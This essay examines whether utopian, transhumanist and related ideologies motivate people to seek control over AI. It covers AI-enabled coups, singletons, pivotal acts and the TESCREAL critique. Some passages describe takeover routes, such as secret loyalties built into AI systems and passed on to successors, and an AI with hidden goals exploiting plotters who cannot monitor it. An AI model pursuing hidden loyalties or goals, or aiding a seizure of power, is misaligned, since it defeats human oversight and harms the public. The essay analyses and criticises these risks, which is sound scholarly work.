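# Utopian and transhumanist ideologies as motives for seizing control over AI

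## What the visions promise and what counts as seeking control

Utopian and transhumanist ideologies about artificial intelligence (AI) hold that advanced AI will bring a radically better world, or minds that surpass present humanity. Some people who build and fund AI believe this. They usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, or superintelligence, which is far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Some of these believers have also tried to gain decisive influence over AI. Critics suspect that the visions disguise an ordinary desire for power, while defenders reply that anyone who expects this much from AI has good reason to care who controls it, and each side may be right about different people.

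### Three visions of the future

The plainest vision is radical abundance, in which AI makes most goods, services and medical care so cheap that scarcity largely ends. This hope is much older than today's AI. The biologist Julian Huxley wrote in his 1957 essay *Transhumanism* that science had taught poor people that nobody need go hungry or stay chronically ill, and he attributed much of the world's unrest to that new belief.

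Posthuman life is a more drastic hope. People would use technology to escape ageing, death and the limits of the human brain, or machines with greater minds would join or replace them. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) wrote of the prospect of endless growth for every human being and counted the 150,000 daily deaths among the evils he was working to end.

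Cosmic expansion means that life from Earth, or its machine successors, spreads to other stars and uses their matter and energy. In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel combined all of these hopes in a list of ten convictions, including a drastic fall in material scarcity, minds that leave biology behind, and intelligent life that steers the evolution of the cosmos. Giulio Prisco, who wrote the first draft of the list, explained that the word "will" in it expresses intention, not inevitability. This matters for control because someone who intends to bring about a future has more reason to seek power over the means than someone who only predicts it.

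The visions also differ in how much depends on who is in charge. Competing companies could deliver cheap medicine, and patients would have little reason to care which company led. The character of the first superhuman minds might depend heavily on who designs them, and a bad start to settling space might be hard to undo. So a believer in posthuman life or cosmic expansion has a more obvious reason to want control than a believer in abundance alone.

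### The movements that carry them

Huxley offered "transhumanism" as a name for the belief that the human species can transcend itself as a whole. He compared humanity to a "managing director" of evolution who had not asked for the job and could not refuse it. In that image, control belongs to the species and not to any person or group within it. Today the word usually means the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and bounded intelligence. In a summary of transhumanism's critics, Globaia dates the organised movement to the late 1980s.

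Extropianism developed in those years around the philosopher Max More. *The Principles of Extropy*, a retrospective by Cordeiro, a former director of the Extropy Institute, dates its formal introduction to 1988. In *The Extropian Principles* (1998), More called it a "brand" of transhumanist thinking. Extropians want more intelligence, an open-ended lifespan and an end to the political and biological limits on further development, and they expect life to move out into space.

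Singularitarians expect humans to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon, an event they call the Singularity. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, an encyclopedia entry on a community website, credits Mark Plus with coining the word in 1991. Yudkowsky then narrowed it to people who thought the Singularity was desirable and worked to bring it about. Later writers have used the term more loosely.

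Cosmism is the oldest name in the group. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and other Russian thinkers used it around 1900, and Goertzel revived it in 2010 for a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos. The essayist Ozy Brennan treats modern cosmism as a near-synonym of extropianism in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*.

The remaining movements are younger and less tied to any one picture of the future. Rationalism here means the community Yudkowsky founded to help people form true beliefs and make good decisions. It gathered around blogs, above all LessWrong, which opened in 2009. Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It took shape around 2010 among charity researchers and Oxford philosophers, whose first concern was global poverty. Longtermism grew out of EA and got its name around 2017. Longtermists hold that effects on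 the far future are among the most important considerations in deciding what to do, so many of them prioritize existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres formed the acronym TESCREAL from the initials of these seven movements, because they regard the movements as one bundle rooted in twentieth-century eugenics.

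Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), which is not one of the seven, want people to build AI as fast as possible, without central restraint. The pseudonymous Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. That July, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) argued that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, that life and markets are such arrangements, and that people should help the process along. The name began partly as a joke at the expense of effective altruists. In a conversation preserved in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalled that effective altruism was popular and that the founders "decided to troll them a bit".

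### Where the movements disagree about AI

The sharpest disagreement is over speed, and Yudkowsky has argued both sides. In 2000 he thought humanity's best chance of survival was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. He argued that delay would leave many living people to die of old age, and that the coercion needed to enforce it would push the work to rogue states or terrorists. Brennan reports that he now wants an indefinite pause because he believes nobody knows how to program an AGI that would not wipe out humanity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen now makes an argument close to Yudkowsky's old one and holds people who push for delay responsible for the deaths that AI could have prevented. Yudkowsky could change his position without giving up the hope of a posthuman future, because the change was in his estimate of whether AI developers could reach it alive.

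Another dispute is over who should steer AI development. Jezos and bayeslord argue that top-down control of a complex society fails even with perfect information, because the people at the top must work with models simple enough for humans to understand. They prefer markets with many competitors and oppose what they call the "anti-AGI factions" of effective altruism. In the Twitter conversation, the complaint was that these opponents would "give the keys to a few hall monitors". Yudkowsky supports a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that develop AI in defiance of it. This would give a great deal of control to governments, though not to Yudkowsky himself.

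These ideologies also differ over who should inhabit the future. Transhumanists generally want to enhance humans. The founders of e/acc say they have no particular allegiance to biological life, which brings them close to successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI or posthuman minds to replace humanity.

Torres thinks these quarrels are shallow, and describes the futures that e/acc and effective altruism seek as "more or less identical" in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. Brennan, a critic of Torres, partly agrees. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to shape the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this common ground to the background that American Republicans and Democrats share while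 still disagreeing about nearly everything practical.

Several of the founding texts oppose concentrated power. In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) opposed authoritarian control, central command by self-appointed experts and any plan for a perfect society. Yudkowsky wrote that no institution had authority over a Singularitarian who had not granted it. But More and the e/acc founders chiefly oppose the coercive authority of states and regulators, and More expressly allowed for hierarchical companies so long as their members could leave. A founder with complete command of an AI company could consistently endorse most of these manifestos.

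### A scale of control

Seeking control means trying to gain decisive say over advanced AI, which can involve very different acts. The mildest is trying to build the leading product. A company whose model most customers prefer can set prices and technical standards and shape customers' habits. Companies ordinarily try to win that position with a better product, and doing so is lawful. A dominant company gets into legal trouble when it shuts out its rivals or abuses its position.

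A majority of votes in a company comes next. Its holder can elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive. Founders often keep such a majority while owning a much smaller part of the company, because their shares carry extra votes. This too is lawful and common in the technology industry, and investors who dislike it can choose not to buy shares.

Sole command of the most capable AI system gives a person more power than a majority of a company's votes, because a majority holder still needs employees, who can object, resign or talk to the press. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, and that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this dependence. They think executives or officials could demand exclusive access to the best systems on grounds of security or productivity. A company normally decides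 for itself who may use a model it has not released, so someone could gain a great deal of power this way without breaking any law.

An AI-enabled coup is the illegal seizure of a state with the help of AI. Davidson and colleagues describe several routes. A head of state could replace soldiers with machines that obey one person. A chief executive could have a company's AI workforce build secret loyalties into the next generation of systems, which would pass them on to later systems until they reached the military. A small group with exclusive access to AI could use it for weapons design, hacking and political strategy. The researchers call such a coup "wholly illegitimate" and say it could happen in an established democracy.

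The strongest form of control is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* (2005): a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine would all qualify, and Bostrom allows that a singleton might be good, bad or neutral. Whether creating one would be lawful depends on whether it is done by treaty or by force. Someone can argue for a singleton without seeking to run it. *The Plan to Singularity*, an early strategy document by Yudkowsky, set the goal of bringing about at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe. This goal gives power to a new kind of mind and leaves open how much its makers would keep.

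Davidson and colleagues think it most plausible that a person who ends up seizing power began by seeking much less of it. Wanting a majority of votes is therefore weak evidence that a founder wants a coup. Even a sincere denial of larger ambitions offers little reassurance, because those ambitions could develop later.

### Motive, rationalization or accompaniment

Davidson and colleagues list personal aggrandisement, ideology and fear of a worse outcome among the possible reasons for seizing power, but make no claim about how common any of them is. Finding out whether ideology plays a part in a given case requires separating three hypotheses, which lead to different expectations. The vision may be a motive, meaning that the person would not seek control without it. It may be a rationalization that the person uses, knowingly or not, to justify something they wanted for other reasons. Or it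 may be a mere accompaniment, a belief the person sincerely holds but that neither causes the bid for control nor is used to excuse it.

| | Motive | Rationalization | Accompaniment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control would serve the vision equally well | The person accepts it | The person refuses and finds new reasons | The person decides on other grounds, such as money |
| Order of events | The vision comes before the claim to control | The claim comes first, or the vision changes to suit it | No regular order |
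| Similar people without the vision | They seek less control | They seek as much | They seek as much |
| Private words | They match the public ones, and the vision comes up when control is at stake | They give other reasons, unless the person is self-deceived | They mention the vision, but seldom in discussions of control |

Willingness to share is the most telling of these tests, and Yudkowsky came close to stating it in 2000. By his definition, anyone who would count another person's success in creating superhuman AI as a failure was not a Singularitarian. A Singularitarian could believe that the first group to build AI would control the universe, but had to be willing to let a fellow Singularitarian build it. The test is hard to apply because it only counts if the others would do the job equally well. A sincere believer may refuse to share because the proposed partners seem careless or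 wicked, and an outsider will struggle to tell that judgment from vanity. The test works best when the person has already admitted that the others would do the job properly.

Whether a person held the vision before seeking control is easier to check but proves less. Many people in AI read science fiction as teenagers, so the vision will nearly always come first, even for those whose later ambitions have nothing to do with it. The reverse order is more informative, because a person who demanded control of a company before taking any interest in humanity's future cannot have made that demand for the future's sake.

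Comparing believers with non-believers can provide evidence that an ideology does not motivate people to seek control. It cannot show whether the ideology rationalizes that pursuit or merely accompanies it, because in both cases the person would have sought control anyway. Non-believers are easy to find. Brennan notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies, and founders in other industries also keep their voting power. But the comparison has to be between people with similar opportunities, since few people, whatever they believe, are in a position to control an AI company.

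A founder may have mixed motives, wanting both to save the world and to be the one who saves it. If either wish alone would have been enough to make them seek control, taking away the vision would change nothing. The vision would then not count as a motive under the strict definition, which seems too harsh. It is often more sensible to ask how much further up the scale someone went because of the vision than whether the vision was the cause.

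### Why motive is hard to establish

People do not reliably act on their beliefs or know why they act. Brennan cites studies by the philosophers Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel which found that professional ethicists mostly ignore their own conclusions outside the classroom. If that holds for ethicists, a chief executive's professed concern for future generations is weak evidence of their motives. Brennan adds that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their conclusions, so their professed beliefs should count as stronger evidence. Executives also have an incentive to talk about grand purposes, which attract staff, investors and public goodwill whether or not anyone in charge believes in them.

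No single kind of evidence overcomes these difficulties. Philosophical argument can show whether a vision gives any reason to seek control, but people also act on bad arguments. Intellectual history and public writing show when people held certain beliefs. Private emails record what people said while bargaining over control, when they did not expect the public to read it, whereas sworn testimony comes years later from witnesses with a stake in the verdict. Voting structures show how much power a founder kept and under what conditions the founder would lose it. Surveys and experiments can compare believers with other people but seldom reach the few who run AI companies. Earlier attempts to gain power for the sake of a better world have an advantage over all these sources because the people involved have already had the chance to give the power back.

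## Arguments from a great future to control of AI, and where they break

People who hope for cosmic expansion, radical abundance or superhuman successors can use any of these hopes to argue that a particular person or group should control AI. Philosophers and AI theorists who share the hopes have published most of the premises for these arguments, but few of them draw that conclusion, and several have argued against it.

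### Cosmic expansion

The most ambitious argument starts from the size of the future. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10^13 stars, and that an advanced civilization could use each star to power 10^42 computer operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17. About 10^38 simulated human minds could therefore run at once, so a century's delay loses about 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 every second. For readers who doubt that people can be simulated, he made a second estimate with ten billion biological humans around each star. The loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

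Bostrom argued that a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, should care more about whether expansion happens than how soon, even though these numbers seem to favour haste. Bringing expansion forward one second would apparently do more good than almost any charity, but failing to expand at all would lose far more than expanding late. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled cosmos would flourish for just one billion, then raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point is worth one percent of that time, or ten million years of delay. He therefore reduced the utilitarian's duty to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" People who now use his paper's title, "astronomical waste", usually mean the loss from never expanding, or from expanding badly, according to an encyclopedia entry of the same name on the Effective Altruism Forum.

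Bostrom's paper contains no view about who should control the technology. A believer who wants to end up in charge has to add several steps:

1. The future could hold so many good lives that lowering existential risk matters more than almost anything else.
2. Rivalry between AI developers raises that risk, because each must cut corners to keep up.
3. A single authority above them all could end the rivalry.
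4. Whoever first gains a decisive lead in AI could become that authority.
5. I would use the position better than the people who would otherwise hold power, so I should try to get it.

Bostrom has argued for the opening step and has at least taken seriously the claims about rivalry, a single authority and a decisive lead. In his note on singletons, his term for a world with a single highest authority, he wrote that a world with many independent powers may be unable to prevent arms races or a race to colonize space that uses up the resources at stake, while a good singleton could prevent both. He thought some singleton would probably form eventually, and that a breakthrough in AI was a plausible route because the leader could use its technology to keep others from catching up.

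Bostrom did not argue that any particular person should try it, and parts of the same note count against doing so. He says that setting up a fairer singleton in advance might prevent an individual or small elite with a decisive technological lead from harming everyone else or taking most of the resources. He also explains that bad government does limited damage today because when one state ruins its economy, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and its reformers can point to happier countries. Nobody inside a bad singleton would have these remedies, and its rulers might use surveillance and mind control to make it permanent. A permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense because it would destroy most of humanity's potential, so someone who takes the astronomical numbers seriously has as much reason to fear a bad singleton as to fear having none.

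### One decisive act

Someone who finds world government too ambitious might aim for a single decisive act instead. Yudkowsky and his colleagues use the term "pivotal act" for an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, in practice by ending the danger that somebody builds a lethal AI. They keep the definition narrow to exclude work such as research on how driverless trucks affect unemployment. One of their examples is to scan fifty researchers' brains and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. In one calendar year, each copy could do 10,000 years of work on how to make AI safe. A cruder example is to release tiny machines that melt the world's AI chips, which Yudkowsky calls unrealistic but uses to convey the scale of action he has in mind.

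*Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022), a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an argument for such an act that its author had heard from dozens of people. According to this argument, AGI could kill everyone unless its builders align it, meaning they get it to pursue the goals they intend. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

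The post accepts the premises but not the conclusion, because the group with the AGI does not have to do everything itself. Well before reaching AGI, a company would have new capabilities that it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and who could then help to regulate the technology. The post agrees that humanity should have some means of shutting down runaway AI in an emergency, and objects only to AI companies planning to build and use it. A company with such a plan would have to hire people who can tolerate hostility to the rest of the world, and those employees would be tempted to act rashly as soon as they had the means. Rivals who heard of the plan would race harder and might fear for their physical safety.

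One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Pivotal Act Intentions* held that having a single team act alone was still a far easier problem than the alternative, even with all these drawbacks. This attitude rests on a belief that time is limited. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argued that people would have to get alignment right on the first critical try, though he did not claim that any of it was impossible given a hundred years and unlimited retries. If he is right, a group that waits for governments to agree may wait too long.

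Another commenter pointed out a real gap in the plan by asking what the team would do after melting the chips, when every government on Earth considered it an enemy. The team would have to hold off the world's armies and stop anyone from rebuilding the chips, perhaps for decades. By then the single act would have turned into lasting rule, with all the dangers that Bostrom saw in a bad singleton. A reader of the forum post suggested a compromise: a group with more political support could achieve the same result with a weaker AI, which would be easier to make safe. A critic quoted in *Pivotal acts means something specific* would rather drop the concept of a pivotal act, because it "nudges people to come up with heroic actions", which is seldom how people make complex systems safer.

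### People who are already alive

Both of these arguments rest mainly on lives that have not begun. On a "person-affecting" view, only people who exist now or will exist anyway matter, so a life that never starts is no loss to anyone. Bostrom considered this view in 2003. He reasoned that if nobody now alive could hope to see the cosmic future, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. But he thought it rash to put the chance of living long enough to see it below about 1%. Given that chance, people who hold the view have a strong reason to want that future to come quickly, because anyone who dies of old age first will miss it.

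Bostrom later put numbers on this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If superintelligent medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence had a probability x of immediately killing everyone, it would still lengthen expected life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, meaning x is below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the acceptable risk would fall to about 33%.

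That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk over time, the best delay is usually under ten years. Longer waits make sense when the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. For many parameter settings, he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called this sort of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. The simple calculation would also justify killing 97 of every 100 people so that the other three could live for 1,400 years, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Hardly anyone would accept that. In a preface to the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stressed that the paper leaves out other important factors, including the interests of possible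 future generations.

The plan to hurry and then pause gives someone a modest reason to want control, because a developer can pause only if its lead is large enough. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes the worry that a leading company would have to skip safeguards if a less careful rival were close behind. This is a respectable argument for a large lead, or for having only one project, but it does not show that one person should command the winning system. The lead would need to last only as long as the pause, and a licensed public project could pause just as well as a private one.

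### Abundance

If AI makes everyone rich, who owns it may hardly matter. Bostrom gives an extravagant version of this argument in his 2025 paper. If one AI investor ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, every person now alive could have ten solar systems, which is more than enough for almost anything a person could want to consume. At least one of today's major investors is probably that generous, and if not, governments could raise the same amount with a tiny tax.

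Bostrom offers several reasons not to rely on this. Other civilizations may have a claim to the galaxies. Generous people may behave differently once they own so much. Some people want more than others have, and no quantity of goods can satisfy that desire for everybody. A promise of solar systems may also sound too fantastic to calm a rival government that fears losing the race. A more basic weakness is that the argument concerns consumption, whereas people also want a say in how they are governed, and without one, someone given ten solar systems may keep them only as long as the giver allows.

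An executive who tells the public that it hardly matters who owns AI, while fighting to keep a personal majority, is applying the argument only to other people. The executive could consistently do both if they believed, for example, that careless owners would cause a disaster before the abundance arrived. But that is an argument about safety, and it needs separate evidence that this executive would be more careful than other owners.

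Bostrom's own proposal is to let one or more companies develop AGI under government safety rules, and to let people and states worldwide buy shares in them. In a preface to the LessWrong version, he wrote that he was offering the model for comparison, not because he was especially convinced of it. He contrasts it with an American nationalized project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Share ownership worldwide has a coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans would have a coefficient of about 0.96, because it would leave out 95.8% of humanity. A project owned by everyone would be more equal than either, but Bostrom doubts that the great powers would agree to one in time.

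These figures describe who would share in the profits, but votes could be distributed very differently. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each, and a special class that might go to founders carries 1,000 votes per share. If one share in every thousand belonged to that class, its holders would have slightly over half the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, and would want a government to remain able to block dangerous products. He also concedes that the faster AI advances, the more will depend on the values and competence of the few people in key positions. One person could therefore end up making the important decisions even in a company that half the world had invested in.

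### Successors

Successionists can make a more radical argument. They hold that mind or intelligence is what matters, whatever body it comes in, and that machines will eventually have more of it than people do. On this view, humans have no special claim to run the future, and their refusal to make way for something greater should not count for much.

The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Robot* (1999), called intelligent machines humanity's children. He thought people should give these machines every advantage and bow out when they themselves had nothing left to contribute. The comparison makes the handover seem gentle, but parents normally choose to have children, and many people would not choose to be succeeded by machines. Anyone who built the successors anyway would be making that choice for them. The usual reason for asking people's consent is that the decision affects their lives. That reason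 applies even if the successors are more intelligent, just as few people would let a genius take an ordinary person's house.

The machines also might not experience anything. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society full of economic and technological wonders with nobody left to enjoy them. A successionist who values minds for their experiences would regard that as a total loss, and might discover the mistake only after it was too late to correct.

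Even if these objections fail, successionism is an odd basis for personal power. If lesser minds should not stand in the way of greater ones, that applies to the founder, who is human, as much as to the people whose objections the founder wants to override. A successionist who wants lasting authority over the successors therefore needs another reason for it. The best available reason is that somebody has to decide which successors to build and when they are ready, and a bad choice might be permanent. This guardianship argument would justify control only until the handover, and only for a person who is better at choosing than the alternatives. A sincere guardian could agree in advance on the conditions for handing over and let someone else judge whether the machines had met them.

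### What "I should control AI" requires

A believer in any of these visions needs four further premises to conclude that they should personally control AI. They must have better judgement than whoever would otherwise decide. Their bid for control must have a good chance of success. The contest must not do much harm, whether the bid succeeds or fails. And there must be no moral rule that forbids the means however good the result.

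An example with invented numbers shows how much these premises matter. Suppose the chance of a good future is 60% if control of AI is shared, for instance by several governments, and 70% if one founder has sole control. A failed bid for sole control would leave behind enemies and a more reckless race, lowering the chance to 40%. If the bid is as likely to succeed as to fail, the overall chance is the average of 70% and 40%, which is 55%. That is lower than the 60% under shared control, so the founder does better not to try.

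More generally, write S for the chance of a good future under shared control, C for the chance under the founder's control, and F for the chance after a failed bid. If the bid succeeds with probability p, it is worth making only when pC + (1 − p)F is greater than S. Rearranged, p must be greater than (S − F) / (C − F). With the numbers above, that is 20 divided by 30, so the founder needs more than a 67% chance of success. Keeping shared control at 60% and changing the other figures gives these results:

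| Good future under own control | Good future after a failed bid | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | The bid never pays |
| 65% | 40% | More than 80% |
| 70% | 40% | More than 67% |
| 80% | 40% | More than 50% |
| 70% | 20% | More than 80% |
| 70% | 55% | More than 33% |

If the founder would do no better than shared control, winning control gains nothing, even if success is certain. A small error in self-assessment can also greatly raise the chance of success the founder needs. A founder who expects to reach 70% but would really reach 62% needs a 91% chance, not 67%.

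The size of the future does not appear in this formula. Multiplying the value of a good outcome by 10^29 makes both choices 10^29 times as valuable and leaves the required chance of success unchanged. Astronomical stakes make it more important that the right people control AI, but they are not evidence of who those people are.

The stakes do have one dangerous effect, which is to make every ordinary harm look negligible. On Bostrom's cautious estimate of ten trillion lives a second, a million deaths matter no more than a delay of a ten-millionth of a second. A utilitarian who accepts that figure, and no other moral rules, could excuse almost any crime that slightly improved the odds. Karl Popper and Isaiah Berlin made a similar complaint about political utopias long before anyone applied it to AI. The same temptation exists in smaller projects that promise to secure humanity's survival, such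 as Elon Musk's plan for a city on Mars. But most people, including many who care a great deal about the far future, think some acts are wrong even when their expected benefits outweigh their harms, and would rule out a coup at any value of p.

The formula more easily justifies milder forms of control. A founder who tries and fails to win a majority of a company's votes does little harm to the world. If failure lowered the chance of a good future only from 60% to 59%, while success would still raise it to 70%, about a 9% chance of winning would be enough to justify the attempt. A founder's vision of a great future can therefore be a fairly good reason to want a strong position in a company but a poor reason to want a coup, even if the founder's values are the same in both cases.

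Defenders of decisive action would also dispute the 60%, saying that the real alternative to their control is a reckless competitor, not a careful group of governments. If leaving things alone gives only a 45% chance of a good future, the founder needs just a 17% chance of success. This reply is logically sound, but it makes the case depend entirely on the founder's estimate of how bad the competitors are, and these are people the founder is trying to beat. Rivals can all reason this way about each other, but they cannot all succeed. If three companies are each trying for sole control, their chances of success cannot add up to more than 100%, so at least two of them must fall below the 67% in the original example.

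There may also be better alternatives to a race. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a joint project with a monopoly on AGI, designed so that the leading country cannot become a dictatorship. Its model is Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a satellite network and gave members votes in proportion to their investment and use. Such a project would end the competition that worries believers in a pivotal act, and no one person would be in charge. But governments would have to agree to it, and those believers doubt that they will in time.

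### The case against trusting one's own judgement

In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Bostrom and two other Oxford philosophers, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, showed why well-meaning people should be wary of acting alone. In one of their examples, a team of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. They all want to do good, but when any member of a group can act for all, the one who acts tends to be the one who has most overestimated the benefits.

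The effect grows with the number of people able to act. Suppose a drastic step would be harmful, and each of several AI companies has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41% with five companies and 65% with ten. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg advise anyone in this position to talk to the others first or, if that is impossible, to ask why nobody else has acted or defer to what the group would decide.

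A defender of decisive action can answer that the others may have worse information or be holding back out of cowardice or self-interest, and that their reluctance is then weak evidence that the step is wrong. This is sometimes true of a whistleblower's colleagues. But a founder with better information can usually show it to somebody. If several people with nothing to gain have seen it and still disagree, the founder should become less confident.

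Yudkowsky made a different case against relying on the builders' judgement. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It should then act where those wishes agreed, rather than pursue its programmers' ideals. He argued that programmers who installed their own values would be hijacking everyone else's future, might be badly wrong, and would give others a reason to fight over who the programmers were. He thought people with opposed creeds could support his design, because each would expect fuller knowledge to prove them right.

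Builders who really adopted this plan would lose much of their reason to seek control, since a competitor who followed the same plan would aim at the same future, though they could still claim to be more competent. The proposal has a serious weakness as a check on power, because people never vote on it and have to accept a machine's prediction of what they would want. Outsiders might be unable to tell whether the machine was extrapolating humanity's wishes or its makers'. Yudkowsky later judged the design far too difficult for a first attempt at AGI and turned to pivotal acts as a simpler goal, which returned the crucial decision to whoever has the first safe system.

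Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord have developed the suggestion that people who are unsure which moral theory is true should imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to how likely they think it is. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply to critics treats the person-affecting view as one caucus in such a parliament, with a voice but no majority. A founder who reasoned like this would have to give seats to theories that forbid coercion and theories that value self-government, and an appeal to large numbers would not be enough for the utilitarian members to outvote them. The founder would also have reason to keep the future open to correction. In principle a single ruler could do that by taking power and then leaving every important question undecided, but the ruler would first have had to be certain enough to take power from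 everyone else.

In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that no human can be trusted with the power an obedient AI would give its operators. People who try to make AI safe usually want it to do what its operators intend, but if it reliably does, those operators gain more power than any human has had before. They could take over secretly, or manipulate the public into welcoming them as leaders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current methods of aligning AI make such misuse easier. This is a problem for the pivotal-act argument, in which a group becomes entitled to act by building an AI that obeys it, because the technical success of building such an AI is no evidence that the group will give it good orders.

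A bid for power could also make the AI more dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the coup report by Davidson and colleagues pointed out that plotters who use AI to overthrow a government have to trust it with the seizure of power, and cannot easily use other people to monitor it. If the AI had hidden goals, the plotters would have given it an ideal opportunity to pursue them. In the worked example, this lowers the chance of a good future even if the bid succeeds, so a founder who expected a 70% chance might end up with a lower one than under shared control.

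Davidson and colleagues want safeguards in place before anyone has the chance to attempt a coup. They say AI developers should train their systems to refuse to help with coups, let auditors search those systems for secret loyalties, and share access to the most powerful models among several groups so that no one has sole access. They think even very powerful people should support this now, while nobody knows who would win. A founder who expects a one-in-five chance of winning, for example, would most likely end up living under somebody else's rule. This argument will be weakest for people who are already sure that they will win, or that only they can be trusted to.

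## The TESCREAL critique and the replies to it

Whether the hope of a great future has led anyone to seek control of AI is a historical question. Gebru and Torres addressed part of it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the paper for which they coined the acronym. The paper appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*. They asked which ideologies drive the race to build AGI, drawing on the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism about AI projects and the money that connects them, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

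The acronym began as a convenience. Torres recalled that early drafts became unmanageable because each influential person belonged to several movements, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation between the two. Bostrom, for instance, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism and ran an Oxford institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

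Gebru and Torres make four claims that readers tend to accept or reject together. They say that the seven movements descend from eugenics, that their members and donors overlap, that all seven seek a utopia built by AGI, and that their talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" protects the powerful. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reader could accept the first three and still doubt the last, which accuses believers of rationalizing.

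### Descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton and declined in the 1970s. Its supporters wanted to change the population over many generations by having people with traits they admired bear more children and stopping people they called unfit from having any. The second wave followed advances in genetic engineering, which seemed to make it possible to alter people within a single generation.

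The critique links eugenics to AGI through transhumanism. Torres argues that eugenicists of the early twentieth century went from wanting to perfect the human stock to wanting to transcend it, and that modern transhumanists inherited this ambition and have newer technology. Huxley fits this account well, since he became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years after publishing *Transhumanism*. Gebru expected only a faint connection between eugenics and AGI until she read an early book on AGI, co-written by Goertzel in 2007, and his Cosmist manifesto. She concluded that he wanted AGI in order to create posthumans, and called the link "direct".

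Gebru and Torres also contend that the old prejudices survived. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, their evidence includes the movements' preoccupation with IQ, offensive remarks by prominent members, and support for the work of Charles Murray, which the summary describes as known for scientific racism. Torres adds that Peter Singer, the philosopher who did most to inspire effective altruism, wrote a 1980s book that defended infanticide for some disabled newborns.

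James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied from the political left in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They share some of the criticisms, especially those of the billionaires, but say that each of these philosophies has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore. They also fear that condemning the whole set will discourage the left from thinking about new technology at all. They made the case again in a 2025 episode of the podcast Bungacast, *Are we living in fast times*, about what a left-wing futurism could offer instead.

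Bostrom traces transhumanism to secular humanism and the Enlightenment, and Brennan points out that atheists have looked for meaning and hope in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. A movement can have several ancestors, so these accounts are compatible with the eugenic one, but they make it harder to say which ancestor explains how transhumanists behave today. Galton also invented the statistical methods of correlation and regression, and using them does not make someone a eugenicist.

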